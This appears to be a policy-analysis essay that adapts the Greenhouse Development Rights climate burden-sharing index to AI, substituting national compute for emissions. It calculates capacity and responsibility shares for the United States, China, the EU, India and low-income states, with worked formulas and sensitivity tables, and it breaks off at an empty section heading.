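# National shares under an AI capacity-responsibility index: the United States, China and poorer states

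## The climate index and what changes when it is applied to AI

The Greenhouse Development Rights framework divides the cost of dealing with climate change among states. Each state's percentage depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and how much its residents can afford to pay. Four researchers at EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute published the framework in 2007 and revised it a year later. Its central index gives each country one number, and the formula behind that number is not specific to carbon. If computing power replaces emissions, the same formula gives national shares of the costs that come from artificial intelligence, such as safety research or helping poorer governments regulate the technology.

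Whether to take such shares seriously depends on how well the substitution works. The income side of the index needs almost no change when applied to AI, but the emissions side needs more.

### One bill and many payers

Governments that agree on a common task and its cost must still decide how to divide that cost, and each simple rule for doing so has a flaw. Equal shares per state would require Tuvalu to pay as much as the United States. Shares by population would require India to pay almost four times as much as the United States. Shares by national income are better, but they treat a subsistence farmer's earnings the same as a banker's bonus and ignore who caused the problem.

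The states that signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 agreed to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle every state has a duty, which depends on what it has done and what it is able to do, but the states set no rule for working out each one's share. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle more crudely, with binding limits for a list of industrialised countries and none for everyone else. American negotiators complained that poorer states were doing too little. Poorer states answered that their own emissions came from meeting basic needs, while those of rich states came from luxuries.

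In *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, Baer, Athanasiou and two colleagues replaced the list with a single scale for all states, which removed the need to argue about whether Singapore or South Korea should change category. They also accounted for differences in income within countries. A rich resident of Mumbai adds to India's obligation just as a rich resident of Chicago adds to America's, and a poor resident of either city adds nothing. They at first thought they had invented the index, but they concede in the Climate Equity Reference Project's *About the Greenhouse Development Rights project* that Kirk Smith, Joel Swisher and Dilip Ahuja had published the general approach in 1993.

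### The formula and the numbers of 2008

The index is a weighted sum:

index = a × responsibility share + b × capacity share, with a + b = 1

Responsibility is a country's contribution to the problem. Capacity is the sum of each resident's income above a development threshold. The formula uses both as percentages of the world total, with a weight of a on responsibility and 1 − a on capacity. The results for all countries therefore add up to 100%, and each country's result lies between its two percentages.

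Calculating the index requires choosing a threshold, a start date and a weight. Baer and colleagues set the threshold, the yearly income below which nobody counts as able to pay, at $7,500 a person. This is in purchasing-power dollars, which convert incomes at rates that equalise what money buys in each country instead of at market exchange rates. The figure is based on an estimate by the economist Lant Pritchett that people typically reach acceptable levels of basic development goals, such as finishing primary school, at about $16 a day, or roughly $6,000 a year. Baer and colleagues added a quarter to that (a half in their first edition) so that the line would sit somewhat above poverty. To estimate how much of a country's income lies above the line, they combined its average income with its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where all incomes are equal, to 1, where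 one person has all the income.

For responsibility, the index counts carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990. The start date reflects a judgement that governments could hardly plead ignorance after the UN's panel of climate scientists issued its first report that year. The index then subtracts the emissions from consumption below the threshold. The roughly 70% of humanity below the threshold had produced only about 15% of cumulative emissions, so this exemption removes little carbon from the count.

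The weights were one half each. The four did not derive them from anything and said that other weights were defensible.

For the United States in 2010, the sum is 0.5 × 36.4 + 0.5 × 29.7, or 33.05, published as 33.1%. The table gives the other relevant results, which Baer and colleagues projected in 2008. Every figure is a percentage of the world total. The income column is calculated from their figures for population and average income.

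| | Population, 2010 | Income, 2010 | Responsibility, 2010 | Capacity, 2010 | Index, 2010 | Index, 2020 | Index, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5 | 20.7 | 36.4 | 29.7 | 33.1 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| China | 19.7 | 11.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| India | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Least developed countries | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

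The income threshold accounts for much of the difference between national shares. China had nearly 12% of the world's income but only half that share of the world's capacity, because about 70% of Chinese income fell below the threshold. The least developed countries, a group defined by the United Nations, had more than a tenth of the world's people but about a thousandth of the bill.

China's share then nearly triples in twenty years, as more of its people cross the threshold and its cumulative emissions grow. The American share falls over the same period because shares must sum to 100 percent, not because Americans were expected to become poorer or cleaner than everyone else. A country whose share falls can still owe more if the total grows.

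These figures depend on the data and method used. China's share was 7.0% in the first edition and fell by about a fifth in the second. The second edition used new World Bank data, which showed that earlier estimates of the size of poorer economies were too high. It also lowered the threshold, changed the formula and replaced current data with projections. The published figures do not show which change caused the fall. The framework also counted every dollar above the threshold equally. A steeper schedule, in which the millionth dollar weighs more than the ten-thousandth, would shift more of the bill to rich countries. The framework's successor, the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, lets users choose the weights, the steepness and the start date, and does not present any one result as correct. That approach also seems right for an AI version, where the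 inputs are worse.

### Compute in place of carbon

Applying the climate index to AI requires replacing two of its parts. Computing power, or "compute", replaces emissions, and some burden that AI creates replaces the cost of addressing climate change. Capacity can stay, because a dollar above the threshold can pay for a model-testing laboratory as well as a sea wall.

The compute that matters most for risk is frontier compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A newer chip that does twice the work counts as two. Compute is a practical measure because chips and data centres are physical things that people can count, unlike algorithms or talent.

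A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and a good part of it stays in the air for centuries. It therefore makes sense to add up a country's emissions over decades and treat the total as its contribution to the harm, although Baer and colleagues had to leave out some complications, such as deforestation and goods that one country makes and another consumes. Compute has no such fixed link to harm. A thousand chips running for a month may train a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, answer customers' questions, or help someone break into a bank, and the number of chip-hours is the same each time. Chip-hours also don't accumulate in the way carbon dioxide does. The trained model lasts, but its owner may delete it and a stranger may copy it. National compute is at best a proxy for the risk a country creates, much as kilometres driven are a proxy for the accidents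 a driver will cause.

Motor insurers use kilometres driven as a rough proxy for risk, and compute can still be useful as a similarly rough proxy. The comparison also suggests that responsibility for AI could mean responsibility for creating risk. Emissions since 1990 have already warmed the planet, but most of what people fear from advanced AI has not happened, so a charge on compute would be closer to an insurance premium than to a debt for past damage.

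A harder problem is that compute is also useful. Carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product of generating electricity, and solar panels can supply electricity without it, but AI's benefits depend on the compute itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the concentration of compute in a few organisations as a possible danger and wider access in the Global South as a gain, partly because wider access could strengthen international coordination on governance. An index based on compute would increase a poor country's obligations as it gained that access.

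The climate framework had a milder version of the same problem, since poor countries need energy, and dealt with it by exempting emissions below the threshold. That exemption does not carry over to AI. Baer and colleagues assumed that emissions within a country rise in proportion to income, which let them calculate the poor's share and subtract it. But a data centre outside Nairobi may serve customers in Europe, and there is no sensible way to divide its chips among Kenyan households. An AI index can protect poor people on the capacity side, but protecting them on the responsibility side would require another method.

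The climate index could be applied to an assumed total cost. If the world had needed a trillion dollars for climate action in 2020, the United States would have owed about $290 billion, China $100 billion and India $12 billion. A state could instead take its percentage as a quantity of emissions to cut, at home or by paying for cuts abroad. Because the true cost was uncertain, obligations were stated for each 1% of world income that the effort might take. For AI, nobody has agreed on a total or on what the money would buy. The index can still produce each state's share, but a share of an unspecified total doesn't oblige any state to do anything in particular.

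The Climate Equity Reference Project stresses that its framework divides an effort, not a physical resource such as "atmospheric space". Likewise, a state with a 30% share in an AI index would owe 30% of the effort, but the share would not entitle it to 30% of the world's permitted compute. This distinction can seem minor for carbon, but for AI it determines whether a large share is a burden or an advantage.

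### Differentiated duties for AI, so far without numbers

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is the fullest existing proposal to apply the climate principle to AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead the programme that produced it. The programme argues that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens under rules they had little part in writing. Citing United Nations figures, it notes that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", with the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. An appendix cites the climate convention's principle as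 a precedent, along with the special treatment of developing countries in world trade rules.

The proposal contains no formula, weights or shares. Its criteria are also lopsided compared with the climate phrase, because development, technology and governance are all forms of ability. None measures what a state has contributed to the problem, unless technological capacity is meant to measure both. China, for example, could argue for lighter duties as a developing country while others argued for heavier ones because of its technology, and the proposal gives no way to settle the dispute. With explicit weights, the parties would at least have to state how much each consideration counts.

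Other work addresses the idea indirectly. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the climate principle, by way of the Kyoto Protocol, as a major example of international law that accounts for states' capabilities. A report summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls for an overhauled version of the principle that covers climate change and AI together, but it focuses on emissions linked to AI, not the dangers of the models.

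Existing studies provide numbers for related questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert judgements, in which 272 experts scored how responsible various actors are for addressing each risk, from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models received the highest scores. Governments, regulators and standards bodies got median scores of 4 to 5 on most risks, and users got "moderate" at most. These scores are for kinds of actor, so they don't show how to divide a duty between the United States and China. The study's definition of responsibility also combines obligation, capability and causal influence, whereas the climate index separates cause from ability so that people can debate the balance. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) scores individual countries, but on how far they put human-rights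 principles for AI into practice. A government could score very well on it and owe almost nothing under a burden-sharing index, or the reverse.

A short search in October 2026 found no published index that gives states numerical shares of an AI burden. The shares in the following sections are therefore calculated here from published data, with the inputs stated so that readers can repeat the calculations or change the inputs.

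### The reference case

All the calculations use the same set of choices, called the reference case. It keeps the equal weights of 2008, so ten more percentage points of the world's compute add five points to a country's index. It sets the development threshold at about $12,000 a year in 2024 purchasing-power dollars, which is roughly the old $7,500 adjusted for nearly two decades of inflation. It counts compute in the country where the chips are, whoever owns or rents them, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's responsibility, not America's. It subtracts nothing for compute that serves the poor, because there is no good way to do so.

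A 1990 start date would make no sense for AI, because most of the world's AI chips are only a few years old.

"Low-income states" means the countries in the World Bank's low-income group. This group overlaps with the least developed countries in the 2008 table but is not identical to them, so the table's 0.1% is a precedent for the poorest states but is not directly comparable with later results. The 2008 projections listed the low-income group separately, with 0.2% of the bill in 2010, rising to 0.5% by 2030.

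## Capacity: national income above a threshold

Two countries with the same population and average income can differ in how much they can pay. Baer and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Fairland and Unfairland, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. Everyone in Fairland earns exactly $5,000. In Unfairland, 99% of people earn $1,000 and the other 1% earn $401,000. With a threshold of $7,500, Fairland has no capacity because nobody earns more than the threshold. Unfairland has a capacity of about $3.9 billion because each of its 10,000 rich residents earns $393,500 above the threshold.

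### The formula

No country publishes a list of everybody's income, so the calculation has to assume a shape for the distribution. The most widely used is the lognormal, according to the documentation of International Futures, a long-range forecasting model. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of incomes follow the normal bell curve, which gives many modest incomes and a long tail of high ones. Kemp-Benedict (2007), one of the four researchers behind the climate index, published code for such distributions and wrote that they fit national incomes "pretty well".

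Average income m and the Gini coefficient G fix the whole curve. With a threshold T, the steps are:

s = √2 × Φ⁻¹((1 + G)/2)

u = ln m − s²/2

capacity per person = m × Φ((u + s² − ln T)/s) − T × Φ((u − ln T)/s)

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The spread of the log incomes is s, and the median income is e^u. In the last line, the first Φ is the fraction of national income that goes to people who earn more than T, and the second is the fraction of the population who earn more than T. Subtracting T for each of those people leaves what they earn above T.

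The result also equals m − T plus the average shortfall, which is how far people below the threshold fall short of it, averaged over the whole population. In a rich country hardly anyone is below the threshold, so capacity is close to m − T and the Gini makes little difference. Where average income is near or below the threshold, the shortfall accounts for most or all of the capacity, and the Gini has a large effect.

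The 2008 results for India offer a check on the formula. Baer and colleagues put India's average income in 2010 at $2,818, with nearly 6% of Indians above the $7,500 threshold, and gave India 0.7% of world capacity. With a Gini of 0.455, the formula reproduces both results, giving 5.8% of people above the threshold and a 0.7% share of capacity.

### From $7,500 to $12,000

American consumer prices rose by about 61% between 2005 and 2024 (the official index rose from an average of 195.3 to 313.7). Adjusting for this raises $7,500 to $12,046, which the reference case rounds to $12,000 a year, or about $33 a day. If the $7,500 was in 2008 dollars, the result is nearer $10,900.

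This is far above any official poverty line. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) gives three daily lines in 2021 prices: $3.00 for extreme poverty, $4.20 as typical of lower-middle-income countries and $8.30 as typical of upper-middle-income countries. The highest is about $3,500 a year in 2024 prices.

The World Bank's "prosperity standard" is a better match. The bank set it at $25 a day in 2017 prices, close to the income of a typical person in a country that has just reached high-income status. The World Economic Forum's *The state of world prosperity* (2024) describes the same amount as enough for a typical middle-class life. Our World in Data gives the newer value of $28 a day. Both values come to between $11,600 and $11,900 a year in 2024 prices, so the updated threshold is almost the same as a standard that others chose for other reasons.

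The match raises the question of whether $12,000 is too generous, since it exempts people up to a level that the Bank regards as prosperous. On the other side, an article on GlobalDev, a development research blog, argues that people at the $6.85 line, since replaced by the $8.30 line, still gain a lot from every extra dollar. It proposes $21.50 a day, or about $10,000 a year in 2024 prices, as the upper limit of poverty. Baer and colleagues started at $9,000 and came down to $7,500 because the lower figure fitted estimates of where people in China and India begin to have some discretionary income.

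Adjusted only for prices, the threshold has fallen from 88% of the world's average income in 2005 to about half now, because the world has become richer and statisticians have revised the data. Keeping it at 88% would put it at about $21,000. Raising it by more than inflation has some precedent. The World Bank notes that its poverty lines for middle-income countries partly reflect rising national standards of what counts as poverty. But an absolute line is easier to defend if the purpose is to protect basic needs, since these don't become more expensive just because other people get richer.

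### The United States and China

The 2024 inputs used here are round approximations of population, GDP per person and Gini coefficients. The World Bank (2025) added 2024 national accounts and population figures to its World Development Indicators in July 2025. The results below are provisional until someone recalculates them with those figures, and they are reliable to two significant digits at most.

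| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average income m, purchasing-power dollars | 85,800 | 27,100 |
| Gini G | 0.418 | 0.360 |
| s | 1.4142 × 0.5505 = 0.7785 | 1.4142 × 0.4677 = 0.6614 |
| u | 11.3598 − 0.3030 = 11.0567 | 10.2073 − 0.2187 = 9.9886 |
| Fraction of people above $12,000 | Φ(2.137) = 0.9837 | Φ(0.901) = 0.8162 |
| Fraction of income they receive | Φ(2.916) = 0.9982 | Φ(1.562) = 0.9409 |
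| Capacity per person | 85,645 − 11,804 ≈ $73,840 | 25,498 − 9,794 ≈ $15,700 |
| Population | 340 million | 1,409 million |
| National capacity | $25.1 trillion | $22.1 trillion |

The American result is only about $40 more than m − T, which is $73,800, so it hardly matters here if the lognormal misjudges the very top of the distribution. Schield, in *Statistical Literacy and the Lognormal Distribution*, finds the lognormal a fairly good fit to American household incomes in 2016, but also reports that estimates of the top 1%'s share of income run from 5% to 40%. Whichever estimate is right, almost all the income in question is above $12,000 whoever receives it.

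China has changed far more since the climate index appeared. Baer and colleagues estimated that in 2010 more than 75% of Chinese people would be below the threshold and China would have about a fifth of America's capacity. With the 2024 values, fewer than 20% are below it, and China's capacity is 88% of America's.

### World shares

Each country's share depends on the world total, so the same calculation must be done for the rest of the world. The next table treats the EU as one country and sorts the remaining states into the World Bank's income groups. The group Ginis are rough estimates because each group's curve must also account for income gaps between its members. These estimates have little effect on the largest shares. For instance, lowering the Gini of the other upper-middle-income states from 0.45 to 0.40 raises the American share by 0.1 points.

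| | Population, millions | Income per person, $ | Gini | Capacity per person, $ | Capacity, $ trillion | Share of world income, % | Share of world capacity, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 85,800 | 0.418 | 73,840 | 25.1 | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| China | 1,409 | 27,100 | 0.360 | 15,700 | 22.1 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| EU | 450 | 62,700 | 0.33 | 50,720 | 22.8 | 14.5 | 19.1 |
| India | 1,451 | 11,200 | 0.255 | 1,730 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
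| Other high-income | 615 | 59,000 | 0.38 | 47,070 | 28.9 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| Other upper-middle-income | 1,350 | 21,500 | 0.45 | 11,380 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| Other lower-middle-income | 1,880 | 8,300 | 0.40 | 1,420 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Low-income states | 640 | 2,300 | 0.40 | 17 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.009 |
| World | 8,135 | 23,900 | | 14,700 | 119.6 | 100 | 100 |

The United States has 21% of world capacity, China 18.5% and the low-income states together about 0.01%. China's economy is larger than America's in purchasing-power dollars, but its capacity is smaller because the threshold exempts up to $12,000 of income per person, and China has 1.4 billion people to America's 340 million.

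In the reference case, the low-income states have about $11 billion of capacity among 640 million people, so they owe almost nothing under the capacity part of the index.

The formula magnifies errors in average income. If China's true average were 5% lower, its capacity would fall by about 8% and its share would fall to 17.3%. The same error for the United States would lower its share by about one percentage point. Such errors are quite possible in purchasing-power data, which depend on price surveys carried out only every few years. The World Bank expects to release the next round, with prices for 2024, in 2027.

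### What moves the shares

The table below repeats the calculation with one choice changed at a time. All figures are percentages of world capacity.

| | United States | China | EU | India | Low-income states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 21.0 | 18.5 | 19.1 | 2.1 | 0.009 |
| No threshold | 15.0 | 19.7 | 14.5 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Threshold $3,500 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 15.9 | 6.7 | 0.14 |
| Threshold $7,500 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 4.2 | 0.03 |
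| Threshold $20,000 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Market exchange rates, purchasing-power threshold | 32.5 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Market exchange rates throughout | 40.0 | 8.9 | 22.4 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Higher Ginis for all | 19.2 | 18.6 | 17.3 | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| Progressive, full count from $50,000 | 27.0 | 13.3 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

China has more capacity than the United States at any threshold below about $8,650 a year, and less at any threshold above it. People seriously defend thresholds on both sides of that figure. At the original threshold of $7,500, China has the largest capacity of any single country, but if that threshold is adjusted for inflation, the United States does. A negotiator could therefore get either result by arguing about price indices.

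China's share stays between 19.6% and 19.9% at every threshold shown from zero to $7,500, because what China loses to the exemption it gains back as poorer countries drop out of the total. India's share, by contrast, falls from 8.4% to 2.1% as the threshold rises from zero to $12,000. China's share falls substantially only when the threshold approaches the incomes of ordinary Chinese people, whose median income in this model is about $21,800.

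*National Fair Shares* (Athanasiou, Kartha and Baer, 2014) includes a setting with no threshold as a lower bound for climate obligations, but calls it "difficult (if not impossible) to justify in equity terms".

### Whose income is GDP?

The average incomes above are GDP divided by population, as in the climate index. Much of GDP, including what companies invest and governments spend, never reaches households, so people appear richer in the model than in household surveys.

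With these inputs, the formula puts about one billion people below $3,500 a year, the equivalent of the World Bank's line of $8.30 a day. The Bank, using household surveys, counted 3.8 billion in 2022. A threshold of $12,000 in GDP per person is therefore much easier to meet than a prosperity standard of $28 a day in a household survey, even though the two amounts are nearly equal.

Household consumption is roughly 40% of GDP in China and 68% in the United States. If everyone in each country consumed that fraction of their income, a person exactly at the threshold would consume about $13 a day in China and about $22 in the United States. If the formula used average consumption instead of average GDP, with the same Ginis and threshold, China's capacity would fall from nearly nine-tenths of America's to about a fifth.

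That version probably goes too far. People can pay out of savings as well as consumption, and a government can tax profits or redirect investment, which the Chinese state does on a large scale. The obligation would also fall on states, so GDP is a reasonable starting point. But whether the United States and China have nearly equal shares in the reference case depends on treating investment in China as money that could be spent on something else.

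### Exchange rates

The World Bank attributes the gap between purchasing-power and market rates to services that cannot be traded across borders, such as haircuts, which cost less in Chengdu than in Chicago. In 2024 the average Chinese income was about $13,300 at market rates, compared with $27,100 at purchasing-power rates. The average Indian income was about $2,700 at market rates, compared with $11,200.

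Purchasing power is clearly the better measure for deciding who is poor, but it is less clearly right for deciding how much a country can contribute. It would describe the cost to China fairly well if China's share of an AI burden consisted of salaries for Chinese safety researchers. But if China had to pay dollars into an international fund or buy chips at the world price, only the market exchange rate would matter.

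A mixed method applies the threshold in purchasing-power dollars, to find who is above it and by how much, and then converts the surplus at market rates. Athanasiou and colleagues draw their income curves in a similar way, with a threshold that is fixed in purchasing power and so appears at a different market-rate level for each country. Under the mixed method, the American share rises from 21% to 32.5% and the Chinese share falls to 14.1%. This calculation uses approximate market-rate incomes of $43,100 for the EU, $36,600 for other high-income states, $8,700 for other upper-middle-income states, $2,200 for other lower-middle-income states and $750 for low-income states.

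Using market rates for the threshold as well has a much larger effect. The United States then has 40% of world capacity, China 8.9% and India almost none. But under this version, a person in Delhi must earn as many market dollars as a person in Dallas to count as able to pay, even though those dollars buy about four times as much in Delhi. The mixed method is the more serious alternative to the reference case, especially where the obligation is to pay someone abroad. However, a country's share under the mixed method would change with exchange rates even if nobody there became richer or poorer.

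### Inequality data

The source of the Gini matters little for the United States, China and the EU, but it changes India's result by a factor of more than two. India's average income of $11,200 is just below the threshold, so its capacity of $1,730 per person comes entirely from inequality in incomes.

The reference case's low Gini for India, 0.255, is close to the World Bank's and measures inequality in consumption. Our World in Data points out that the Bank's figures for high-income countries come from surveys of income after taxes and benefits, while those for most poorer countries come from surveys of consumption. Consumption is usually more equal than income because richer households save more of what they earn. The American figure of 0.418 measures income, so India looks more equal in the comparison than it would if both figures measured income.

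India's survey has also changed. Households used to report what they had consumed over the previous 30 days. They now report perishable food for the past week and some infrequent purchases for the past year, which captures more consumption. The World Bank revised its earlier estimates to match and now puts extreme poverty in India at 16.2% in 2011–12 and 2.3% in 2022–23. The new survey is probably a better measure of how poor people live, but it still records little about how much rich people earn.

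The World Inequality Database instead combines surveys with tax records and national accounts to estimate pre-tax income, which gives India a Gini of around 0.6. Changing only India's Gini raises its share of world capacity from 2.1% to 3.0% at a Gini of 0.35, and to 5.6% at 0.60. Changing every country at once is fairer, so the row for higher Ginis uses rough values of the size that pre-tax data produce: 0.62 for the United States, 0.56 for China, 0.48 for the EU, 0.60 for India, 0.55 for other high-income states, 0.62 for other upper-middle-income states and 0.58 for the two poorest groups. India's share is then 5.3%. The American share falls by about two percentage points, because higher inequality puts more people in poor countries above the threshold while adding almost nothing to American capacity.

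The low-income states' share becomes about nine times as large but is still under 0.1 percent. Any estimate for them depends on the top end of an assumed income distribution, which represents a few rich people whom surveys tend to miss.

Estimates of India's share can be unstable. The climate researchers' estimate of its share of world capacity in 2010 fell from 0.7% in their 2008 table to 0.2% in their 2014 table. The threshold was the same, and their estimate of India's average income had risen from $2,818 to $3,171. Either a lower Gini or a change to market exchange rates would reduce the share, but the two tables don't show which was responsible.

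One reason to use pre-tax income in an ability-to-pay index is that a state could tax it, but part of it already pays for schools and pensions and may not be available for AI safety. Anyone repeating the calculation should at least use the same definition of income for every country and note the date of the data. The World Bank (2026) revised its poverty and inequality database again in March, with new or improved surveys for dozens of country-years.

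### Counting higher incomes more heavily

In the reference case, every dollar above $12,000 counts in full. Athanasiou and colleagues also offer a progressive version, which works like a graduated income tax. The first dollar above $12,000 counts for almost nothing, later dollars count for steadily more, and only dollars above $50,000 count in full. They chose $50,000 because it was within the income range of the world's best-paid 1%.

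With the lower threshold at $12,000, someone who earns $31,000 adds $4,750 to national capacity, three-quarters less than the $19,000 in the reference case. Someone who earns $100,000 adds $69,000, about a fifth less than the $88,000 in the reference case.

This version can use the existing formula. Because the rate rises in a straight line, progressive capacity equals the average of ordinary capacity over all thresholds from $12,000 to $50,000. A suitably weighted average of the formula's results at a few thresholds in between is enough.

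The American share rises to 27% and the Chinese share falls to 13.3%. Many Chinese incomes are between the two thresholds and count only in part, while the average American income is above both. The $50,000 threshold is not adjusted for inflation here. If the original was in 2005 dollars, the adjusted threshold would be about $80,000 and the shift towards the United States would be larger.

The 2014 results for climate obligations are consistent with this. Athanasiou and colleagues projected an American index share for 2025 of 19.3% with no threshold, 29.7% with a flat count above $7,500 and 41.0% with the progressive count. China's shares were 17.3%, 11.5% and 8.8%. But these results don't isolate the effect, because each step also moved the start date for emissions back, from 1990 to 1950 and then to 1850, which also raises the American share.

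The argument for the progressive version is that giving up a dollar hurts less the richer a person is, and most income taxes already reflect this. The main argument for the flat count is that it needs one disputed number instead of two. Choosing between them changes the United States' share by six percentage points, more than choosing between the World Bank's Ginis and those based on tax data.

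## Responsibility: which measure of national compute to count

The United States and China have nearly equal capacity in the reference case, so most of the difference between their index shares comes from responsibility. Responsibility depends only on a country's percentage of the world's AI compute, and published figures for China range from about 5 to 18 percent. Some of that spread reflects uncertainty about how much compute China has. The rest arises because some researchers count the chips in a country, while others count the chips its companies own, the electricity those chips use, or the computation used for its developers' models.

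### Chips by location

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. A GPU cluster is a large group of AI chips wired together to work on one task. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

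Epoch compiles its data one cluster at a time, largely from company announcements and press reports. When a company hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch estimates them from the electricity supply. For a planned 700-megawatt site near Atlanta, it assumed the chips would be Nvidia B200s and estimated that there would be 300,000 of them, equivalent to 680,000 H100s.

This method misses unannounced clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. But American clusters can be missing too, so China's true share could be above or below 15%. The snapshot is also old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't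 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, most of the chips now running were installed after the snapshot.

Epoch's database of AI chip imports, introduced in October 2026 and updated in November, is now a better source. It combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, relays yearly figures behind the total showing that the United States received 60–63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

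The reference case counts compute by location, so it uses these shares. Averaging them with the capacity shares calculated earlier gives the United States an index share of 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 21.0, or 46.5%, and China a share of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18.5, or about 14.3%.

Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Anyone who relied on the Malaysian figure would count those chips as Malaysia's instead of China's.

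### Chips by owner

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered, then uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own work on large data centres to assign those chips to the companies that own them. Epoch estimates that Google held about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

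The total for all American companies must be higher. The two Memphis data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Including them brings the figure to about 74% of a world total of roughly 20 million. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and many smaller owners would add to that.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, about half of China's share in the import data. Smuggling may explain much of the gap, because the ownership figures exclude chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the legal chips come to one million, adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to about 8% at the median estimate, 6.5% at the low end and 13% at the high end.

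Some analysts put China's share at about 11%, but they use a different unit, so the number isn't a compromise between the cluster and ownership figures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, measures Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts of electrical power, which gives China 11.5%. In H100-equivalents, the same chips make up only about 5%, because Chinese hardware uses more electricity for the same work. The forecast uses gigawatts because its readers plan power grids. For an index of AI risk, computation is the better unit, since an inefficient chip doesn't make a model more dangerous. Counting chips regardless of performance would raise China's share further, to the 18% that Banyan Hill reports from Epoch's import data.

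H100-equivalents have a weakness too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the unit compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, or 16-bit operations if the chip doesn't support 8-bit. Actual performance also depends on memory and software. If Huawei's chips fall further below their rated speed than Nvidia's do, these figures overstate China's compute.

### A satellite check on China

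Researchers can check some Chinese claims using overhead imagery. Huawei runs a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity in late 2026 at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for computing. In June 2025, when only one of the buildings was running, its capacity was 19,000 H100-equivalents.

According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch measured the site's cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove and inferred the electrical load. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The cooling at four buildings, one of them not yet operating, could support 286 megawatts, which is close to the 304 megawatts of the site's substation and somewhat above the 230 megawatts of its backup generators.

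A satellite check like this works better for buildings than for the chips in them. A half-empty hall looks much like a full one from orbit, so Epoch applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the area. But the result still limits how much compute China could be hiding. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Based on the world total for the end of 2025, China would need two or three more undiscovered sites of Horinger's size to raise its share by one percentage point, and more based on today's larger total.

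Estimates of China's entire stock are much less precise. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents using two methods. One writer added up every known supply of chips, and another worked out what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. They said they were confident in the result only to within an order of magnitude. A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Both totals include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

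The world's stock has kept growing since the end of 2025, when it was 20 million, so dividing these totals by that figure would overstate China's share, at 14% or 23%. If the world's stock were still tripling every year, it would have reached about 29 million by the end of April, and 2.8 million would be a little under 10% of that.

### Training runs, models and users

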